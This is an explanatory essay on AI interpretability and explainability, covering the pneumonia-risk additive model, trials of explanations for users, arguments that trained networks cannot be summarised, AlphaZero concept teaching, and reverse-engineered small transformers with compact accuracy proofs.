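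A doctor can find the error by looking at the asthma graph, which shows a lower predicted risk for "yes" than for "no". Removing the asthma term leaves the other graphs unchanged. Redrawing its graph takes medical knowledge from outside the data, because the records contain no asthmatic patients whom doctors treated at home. Retraining the model without the asthma variable is less safe than editing the finished model. Caruana and colleagues note that the remaining graphs can change when a related variable is removed, so the graph for wheezing, for example, might pick up the same false pattern.

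In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too got earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero. The 1990s team had not recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain, although some of its models were readable, so a readable model still needs someone who looks at the right graph and knows enough to doubt it.

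Caruana and colleagues compared their models with random forests and with LogitBoost, another black box built from many decision trees. They used the pneumonia records and a much larger dataset on hospital readmissions within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
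| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairwise terms did best on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on hospital readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the old network at about 0.86, level with the additive model.

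The model for returns to hospital has 4,456 terms, more than anyone will read, so Caruana and colleagues list the terms that contribute most to one patient's score. One patient with a 93% predicted risk had stayed in hospital 19 times in the past year. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable, since each part has a meaning, but a person could not simulate the whole. Its curves show exactly how the model arrives at a prediction, but they describe correlations, so they don't show whether changing a fact about the patient would change what happens to them.

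### Trust as a feeling and warranted trust

When people say that transparency creates trust, they can mean either a feeling of confidence in a system or warranted trust, which requires the system to be reliable for the decision at hand. A doctor impressed by the neural network's test results might have trusted it completely and been wrong about asthmatic patients, while another doctor might distrust a system that would have saved lives.

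*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far a system actually influences someone. It calls reliance appropriate when a person follows the system where it is better than they are and ignores it where it is worse. Asking people whether they trust a model measures only their attitude. To find out whether transparency helps people use a model well, researchers have to show them some wrong predictions.

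### Experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

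The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others first guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-fact formula were clearly better at guessing the predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting its predictions. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $50,000 between those two groups, so it could have missed a smaller one.

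The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was far too high. Participants who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than those who saw a black box. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had similar results.

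Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they hadn't read the warning, but it made no significant difference for those who had.

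The participants were members of the public doing a low-stakes task with one simple model, and doctors might behave differently. Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the misleading apartment by reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. They had time to examine the model and were looking for a weakness, as Caruana and colleagues were when they checked the asthma graph. The participants had to judge one apartment after another with the formula on the screen. Transparency can therefore make trust in a model more warranted, because experts can correct the model in advance, even if it doesn't help everyday users notice its errors.

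### Recent trials of explanations

In most later trials, people instead see a black-box model's answer with or without an explanation of it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People given AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no help. But in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people given AI advice alone. The studies most at risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average effect may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

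Trials with medical staff follow a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with AI predictions. Highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. Explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse.

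Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, with help from a network that compared images with prototypes, like the bird-recognition network from Rudin's group. Seeing the network's predictions cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but with so few people that further drop could easily be due to chance. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates but had no significant effect on how much they trusted or relied on the model. One participant went from agreeing with the model about half the time to agreeing almost always, while another moved the opposite way.

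*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found higher confidence without higher accuracy. Participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after reading its explanation, yet they became more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not improve their accuracy.

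*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that plain-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or two to four percentage points, though the uncertainty range for the 16% estimate runs from no effect to 33%. The explanations did not measurably reduce people's willingness to overrule wrong advice. Explanations can help in some settings, but we can't assume that a particular one will.

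### London's case for tested black boxes

If explanations do so little for the people who use them, doctors might do better to ask only whether a system works, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces involved, but medicine seldom has such complete knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks they are right to use such treatments because careful testing matters more than a theory of how they work.

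Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that preferring a simpler model to a more accurate one puts patients at risk unless the simpler model benefits them in some other way. He would approve each system only for specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with existing practice in trials, and keep checking it afterwards.

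London reads the asthma case differently from Caruana and colleagues. In his view, the model correctly predicted that asthmatic patients who receive the usual care are less likely to die. The mistake was to use it to judge who would be safe without that care. He adds that readable models may even encourage such mistakes, because people take a plausible correlation for a cause.

He also argues that critics hold machines to a standard that doctors do not meet themselves. An experienced doctor weighs a patient's age, other illnesses and history in ways that colleagues cannot inspect, and two equally qualified doctors may disagree. When doctors explain a decision, they may be rationalising it afterwards, as Lipton said of people in general. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* makes a milder version of the argument. It says AI systems should give the kind of clinical reasons people expect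 from doctors, since no doctor could account for every step of their own thinking.

### What a trial can miss

London is right that the pneumonia model was built to answer the wrong question, but the team needed a readable rule to see which patients would suffer, because the general warning about hospital records did not single out asthma. A trial can establish only that a system works under the trial's conditions, and the most informative trial for pneumonia could not be run. Cooper and colleagues explained in 1997 that sending patients home at random would be unethical, since some of them would need hospital care.

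They proposed a trial that gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients with those of other doctors. This would be ethical, but it could still miss the asthma error. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous and would probably admit asthmatic patients whatever the model predicted. The trial would then show that the model is safe when used by doctors who overrule it. That result would no longer apply if a hospital later used the model to make decisions without doctors, or if its doctors grew used to following it.

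A trial can also miss errors that affect rare groups. Suppose a model wrongly sends home a group that makes up 1% of patients, raising their risk of death from 1% to 5%. In a trial where doctors use the model for 2,000 patients, about 20 would belong to this group, and the error would cause fewer than one extra death on average. The overall death rate would hardly change, but the same error could kill many people across a whole country.

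The comparison with aspirin also has a limit. Aspirin's effect depends mainly on the patient's body, which works much the same in every hospital. The pneumonia model's predictions also depended on how hospitals treated patients, which the model was meant to change.

The charge of a double standard is fair against anyone who demands a full explanation of every medical decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general. Still, doctors and models fail in different ways. A doctor's reasoning may be just as hidden as a model's, but the doctor has learned about asthma from sources other than survival statistics. One doctor's bad habit also affects only that doctor's patients, while a model repeats its mistake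 in every hospital that uses it.

Reading a model cannot replace testing it. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. A false pattern that fit medical opinion, as the old theory of breast surgery did, would look reasonable on a graph, and only a trial would expose it.

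## Go and the argument that learned knowledge cannot be summarised

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a doctor could check each of them on a graph. Nobody has written down how to play Go well in that form. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and computers beat its champions only after researchers trained neural networks to judge positions. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) used Go to argue that some learned knowledge may have no summary short enough for people to understand.

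### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of possible Go games at more than 10^(10^48), or 10^1600 if they include only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options for each. No known short set of rules is enough to play Go well, although people have long tried to condense the game into instruction books.

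Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules for playing Go well as heavy-tailed, meaning that whichever few rules a player starts with, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Three rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, but in Go a thousand rules would work better than ten, and there is no obvious point at which a player could ignore the rest.

A game can have a simple winning strategy even if it has more possible games than Go, so the number of possible games does not show that knowledge of Go cannot be summarised. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go, but a player in a winning position can win by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. The evidence that Go is different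 is that nobody has found such a rule for it, despite a great deal of effort.

The argument is stronger for images and language, where the knowledge comes from the outside world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so the list cannot be made much shorter. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that matches human performance needs much of the same information.

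They also pointed to attempts to compress image classifiers. By 2019 researchers could shrink a trained network in several ways, such as by training a small network to imitate it. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs used as a standard test, they could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not read the compressed networks either. But this figure depends on the methods of the time so, like the size of a compressed file, it is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description.

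The code that trains such a network takes up only a few screens, and students learn it in a course. It sets out the network's layout, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights. Someone who understands these can change them to build a system for another task, whereas the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the original task. Lillicrap and Kording therefore concluded that we understand the code far better than the network it produces, and advised neuroscientists to study how brains learn. They allowed that somebody might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

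### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) used a similar argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, against research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be around a billion times smaller than the model, and they think compression on that scale is unlikely to work. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller.

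The idea predates today's language models. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. They also cite Leo Breiman's 2001 argument that complex, opaque models are far more powerful than neat statistical formulas.

Their main concern is safety. A summary can keep a model's general patterns but drop the exceptions. Much of the model's complexity handles unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the cases where things go wrong. They recommend starting from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. One such method, representation engineering, looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a trait such as honesty, and strengthens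 or weakens them to change the model's behaviour.

Comparing a terabyte with a paragraph probably exaggerates the problem, because a file can be much larger than the information it contains. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Still, a model a thousand times smaller would take up a gigabyte, as much space as about a million paragraphs.

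The point about rare cases also applies to the approach they prefer. A single pattern that represents honesty leaves out nearly everything else in the model, and could also fail in unusual situations. Rare cases are a reason to test any simplified account carefully, whether it starts from neurons or from overall behaviour.

### What the argument can prove

People could conclude from this that no short description of a trained network is complete, that no short description is useful, or that nobody can understand such networks at any level. Only the first conclusion has a convincing proof, and it holds only under certain conditions.

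Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, how likely the system is to give each possible answer to each question. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

length of the explanation + log₂(1/p) ≥ length of the shortest description of the right answer, given the question

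where p is the probability that the system gives the right answer. The proof works by building a description. Anyone with the explanation can calculate p. A standard code gives probable answers short codewords and improbable answers long ones, so it can record the right answer in about log₂(1/p) bits. The explanation and the codeword together describe the right answer, and they cannot be shorter than its shortest description.

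The result is strongest when the "question" is a long list of questions. Suppose that describing the correct labels for a million photographs takes at least 8 million bits, even for someone who has the photographs, and that a classifier predicts the labels so well that the codewords need only 2 million bits. A completely faithful explanation of the classifier must then contain at least 6 million bits, which is about 750,000 characters of text, the length of a long novel.

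Go is an exception. A short program can find a perfect move by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. It would never finish in practice, but description length does not depend on running time, so the best move in any position has a short description. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem does not account for running time, and for Go it sets no useful minimum on the length of an explanation.

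The same is true of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In principle, its training code, the rules of chess and the seed for its random numbers are enough to regenerate every weight. The complexity of its play comes from repeating simple rules, as in Rule 110, and people have no shortcut that avoids the repetition. Knowledge about balloons is different, because no amount of computing will reveal that clowns hold them.

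Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations for future work. They recommend explaining the parts of a system that matter for its use, and they want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that approximate explanations are limited too, because an explanation much simpler than the model must make errors, which grow with the information it leaves out. But one of its theorems falsely assumes that a short program's outputs can carry only a little information about its inputs. A program that copies its input is very short and loses nothing. Even a correct limit on the total error would not show whether the errors fall on cases that matter.

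Experience is a better reason to be cautious about partial explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. The pattern disappeared when they used sentences from another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that seemed to perform one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind also cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a network's features, after disappointing results.

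These cases show that a partial explanation can be much narrower than it first appears, but partial explanations can still be useful. Researchers worked out why a paper label made CLIP misclassify an apple without needing a description of the whole network.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn ideas from a network that plays better than they do. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, written as a vector v.

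To find such a vector, they started from the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It searches through possible continuations and prefers one line of play to others. The researchers recorded the network's activity at each step t of the preferred line (z⁺ₜ) and of a worse line (z⁻ₜ), then solved this problem:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, while keeping v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step

Here v·z means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero, so the vector uses as little of the network's activity as possible. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

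Many of the resulting vectors applied to only one position or captured ideas that people already had. For each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving that concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and kept the concept if it learned to use the concept in others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of those left because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

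Four grandmasters, all former or current world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
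| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

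The results are encouraging, but a sample of four grandmasters is very small. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, since eight gains and two losses totalling 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have worked partly by prompting the players to look for stranger moves in general.

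If the gains are real, people can learn useful parts of a network's knowledge without a complete description of it. But the grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students often do, and the method produces no written description of a concept. When Schut and colleagues tried to describe one in words, they wrote that it seemed to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. That description would not help anyone choose a move. The experiment is better evidence that people can acquire such knowledge than that anyone can explain it.

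Other studies of chess networks have found human concepts in them to varying degrees. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from AlphaZero's activity, although it was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

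### Explanations too long to read

A complete explanation could also be long. Suzuki and Wang treat any excessively long explanation as impossible to understand, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long text can be simple if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They answer that a regular text always has a short equivalent, so their theorem rules it out as well.

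This is correct, but it overlooks texts that are long, irregular and well organised. People can use an encyclopedia without reading all of it because they know how to find the right entry. If a network stored its knowledge as many separate facts, a person might learn how the storage works and look up only the facts behind a particular answer. Caruana and colleagues did something similar with their 4,456-term hospital model when they listed the terms that contributed most to one patient's score.

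The theorem allows this. The right answer to a single question never needs a description much longer than the answer itself, so the theorem cannot require a much longer explanation. Whether a short explanation exists depends on how the network is organised. If every answer depends on a little of every part of the network, looking up the relevant part will not help.

Computers can check explanations that are too long for people to check. Mathematicians have worked with computer-checked proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Similarly, people can use CORELS's proof that none of billions of rule lists is better than the one it chose, without reading them all. A program could compare each step of a long explanation with a network's activity on millions of inputs, including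 many of the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

How much this helps depends on what the program checks. If it proves that a model never recommends sending home a patient with asthma, a doctor can understand the result without reading the proof. If it confirms that a million-page explanation matches the network, people learn that the explanation is accurate but not what it contains. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that only a future superhuman AI could understand some networks. People would then have to rely on that AI's account and would need a way to check whether it was true.

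### A theory of training

The code that trains a network is easier to understand than the network, so researchers can also try to understand what training does in general. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict overall quantities, such as a network's average error, without following every weight. Physicists similarly describe a gas by its temperature and pressure.

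Lillicrap and Kording doubted that this comparison would work for brains. Gas molecules are interchangeable, but each brain cell may be unique and may carry the effects of a lifetime's experience. Simon and colleagues remark that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. They don't expect their theory to reproduce everything a network has learned, so they avoid part of this objection.

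Some regularities in learned systems are surprisingly simple. A language model's average error on new text falls as a power law in the amount of computing used for training. If ten times as much computing reduces the error by 10%, another tenfold increase reduces what remains by another 10%. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the number of weights.

Another regularity concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Take a single weight at distance w from its best value, and suppose the error is ½λw², where λ measures how sharply the error curves. The slope is λw, so one step of gradient descent changes the distance to

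w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If λ is greater than 2/η, the number in brackets is below −1, so each step carries the weight past its best value and leaves it farther away on the other side. Yet training didn't break down when researchers trained several kinds of network on all their data at every step. The largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it would settle near 200. Later work explained that the curvature levels off because the overshooting pushes the weights towards regions where the error curves less. Nobody has yet fully explained why the curvature rises in the first place.

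Parts of the theory are already useful. Engineers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a much larger one, because mathematicians have worked out how to adjust the other settings as a network gets wider. Networks with different designs also seem to learn similar things. For example, image generators with different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

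A complete theory is still a long way off, and the paper's title is a prediction. Nobody can reliably calculate how steep a power law will be from a network's design and data, and the networks that mathematicians can solve exactly are much simpler than language models. Critics point out that decades of work have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks are recent and give researchers many new regularities to explain. They add that limited theories can be useful long before a complete one exists.

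Even a complete theory of this kind would leave many questions about individual answers open, because a law for the average error does not identify which answers are wrong or why. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, and they think learning mechanics could test assumptions that interpretability researchers now take for granted. For example, the search for AlphaZero's concepts relied on the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions in their activity, and a theory of training might show when that is true.

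## Reverse-engineering two small networks

The lessons from AlphaZero produced no written rules, but researchers have taken apart small networks trained on much simpler tasks and written down the algorithms inside them. One network adds numbers, and another picks the largest of four. Both tasks have very short descriptions, so the argument that some knowledge cannot be summarised does not apply to them. Training could still have produced a tangled mechanism, as it did in Wolfram's rule arrays.

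### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112, where 70 + 60 is 17 because 130 is 17 more than a full turn of 113.

There are 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on questions it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". Memorised answers cannot explain the jump, so the network must have learned a method for answering the questions.

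Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by combining rotations. Neighbouring numbers are not next to each other on these circles. On one of them, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. The network stores a number's position as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. For any two angles x and y,

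cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network can therefore get the position of the sum by multiplying and adding the coordinates of the two numbers.

Take 70 + 60 on this circle. Seventy steps make eight full turns and 242.1 degrees, and sixty steps make seven full turns and 156.1 degrees. The cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and the sines are −0.884 and 0.405. So

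cos(x + y) = (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.79

The other identity gives a sine of 0.62. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2 degrees, where 17 lies, since seventeen steps make two full turns plus 38.2 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 17, scores 1. But 25 is only 3.2 degrees away on this circle and scores 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by adding up the scores from five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. On the circle with steps of 35, the number 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 about 1.4.

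### Testing the explanation

This account makes predictions about the network's weights as well as its answers. The final weights turn the activity of 512 neurons into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. If the account is right, those weights should consist of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Nanda and colleagues found that they do, with less than 0.55% left over. The activity of most neurons also depends mainly on one circle. For 433 of them, a simple formula in that circle's sines and cosines accounts for over 85% of the variation in activity.

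The researchers then changed parts of the network and measured its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten waves in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Replace the final scores with a sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
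| Remove the ten waves from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing the ten waves makes the network perform worse than guessing, but removing the rest of its activity slightly improves its performance, so that activity was mostly noise. Nanda and colleagues removed exactly the parts that their explanation identified as important, whereas Jonas and Kording had disabled the microprocessor's transistors without a theory of what to look for.

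Nanda and colleagues also used this explanation to show that the network developed its ability gradually, although its test scores rose suddenly. They kept or removed the five circles at different stages of training to measure how much the network relied on them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000, it built the circular method but still did badly on new questions. Its accuracy jumped only when it discarded the memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours the circular method, which needs smaller ones.

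### Same answers, different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a similar network can do this task in another way. They trained networks to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention used the method just described, which they call Clock. Another, whose attention gave every token equal weight, used a method they call Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 3. The same is true of 2 and 4. For 7 and 11, which also make 6 on a clock, the halfway point lies in the direction of 9, directly opposite 3. All pairs that make 6 have halfway points on one line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network finds the sum by identifying which line the point is on.

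This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are not nearly opposite on another. It got 32.8% of answers right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

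Both networks answer every question correctly, so nobody could tell from the answers which method each one uses. Zhong and colleagues instead looked at the scores each network gives the possible answers. In the Pizza network, the score of the right answer depends strongly on how far apart the two numbers are, while in the Clock network it hardly does.

Many networks use neither method in a clean form. The numbers formed near-perfect circles in only 34% of the study's one-layer transformers, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others they formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Nanda and colleagues had found their method in networks of several sizes, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric addition in an image generator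 that adds numbers shown as pictures. The circular method is evidently common, but researchers have to check each new network for it.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two published explanations of the same network, trained on another algorithmic task, that both seemed valid but contradict each other. They think a promising way to judge such explanations is by how well each one helps to prove something about the network.

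### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this kind of test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no layer of ordinary neurons. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

The attention head first gives more weight to larger numbers, whatever their order, then copies each number into the output in proportion to its weight. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.44. For the input 12, 30, 31 and 33, the weights are as follows.

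| Number | Attention relative to 33 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 90% |
| 31 | 1/3.44² = about 1/12 | 8% |
| 30 | 1/3.44³ = about 1/41 | 2% |
| 12 | 1/3.44²¹ | almost none |

The network therefore outputs 33. The hardest inputs contain three copies of the number just below the largest, such as 33, 32, 32 and 32. The three 32s together get 3/3.44 as much attention as 33, so 33 still gets 53% of the total. If the factor were below 3, the 32s would get more attention than 33. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

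### Turning the explanation into a proof

The simplest way to prove how accurate one of these networks is is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the mechanism, but it soon becomes impractical, since adding a fifth number to each input would multiply the work by about eighty. Gross and colleagues reasoned that someone who understands the mechanism should need fewer checks. They wrote 102 kinds of proof that rely on their explanation to different degrees and applied them to all 151 networks. Each proof gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network.

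| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95% |
| Use a fuller explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70% |

The 95% proof relies on attention producing a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause more error than the most harmful of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, with repeats. If the network gets all of these that are relevant to a given input right, it must also get that input right. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations, in a few versions each.

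The 70% proof avoids checking even these combinations. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful one is present. This saves work but makes the assumptions more pessimistic, so the proof can't rule out that the networks fail on the other 30% of inputs, even though they are 99.9% accurate.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the details of the proof. One useful trick is to split a quantity into its average and its deviations from that average, so that the pessimistic assumptions apply only to the deviations. Without this trick, the guarantee drops from 70% to 35%. Some cruder proofs guaranteed only 0.0003%.

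The guarantees also measure how well the explanation fits each network. Attention followed the simple pattern of size more closely in some networks than in others, and proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for the networks that followed it more closely. A plausible but misleading explanation would not normally support a short proof with a strong guarantee. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no major new insights about the networks.

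### Why small residues add up

An explanation of a trained network usually leaves some small numbers unexplained and treats them as noise. In practice they may hardly matter, because some push the result up and others push it down. But a proof can't rely on them cancelling out unless it shows why they must.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1 in size. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the total is ten times as large. The gap between the typical and worst case is wider when one step feeds into another. If each of ten steps could at most double an error, a proof that relied only on that limit would have to allow for an error 1,024 times the original, even if the actual error never grew.

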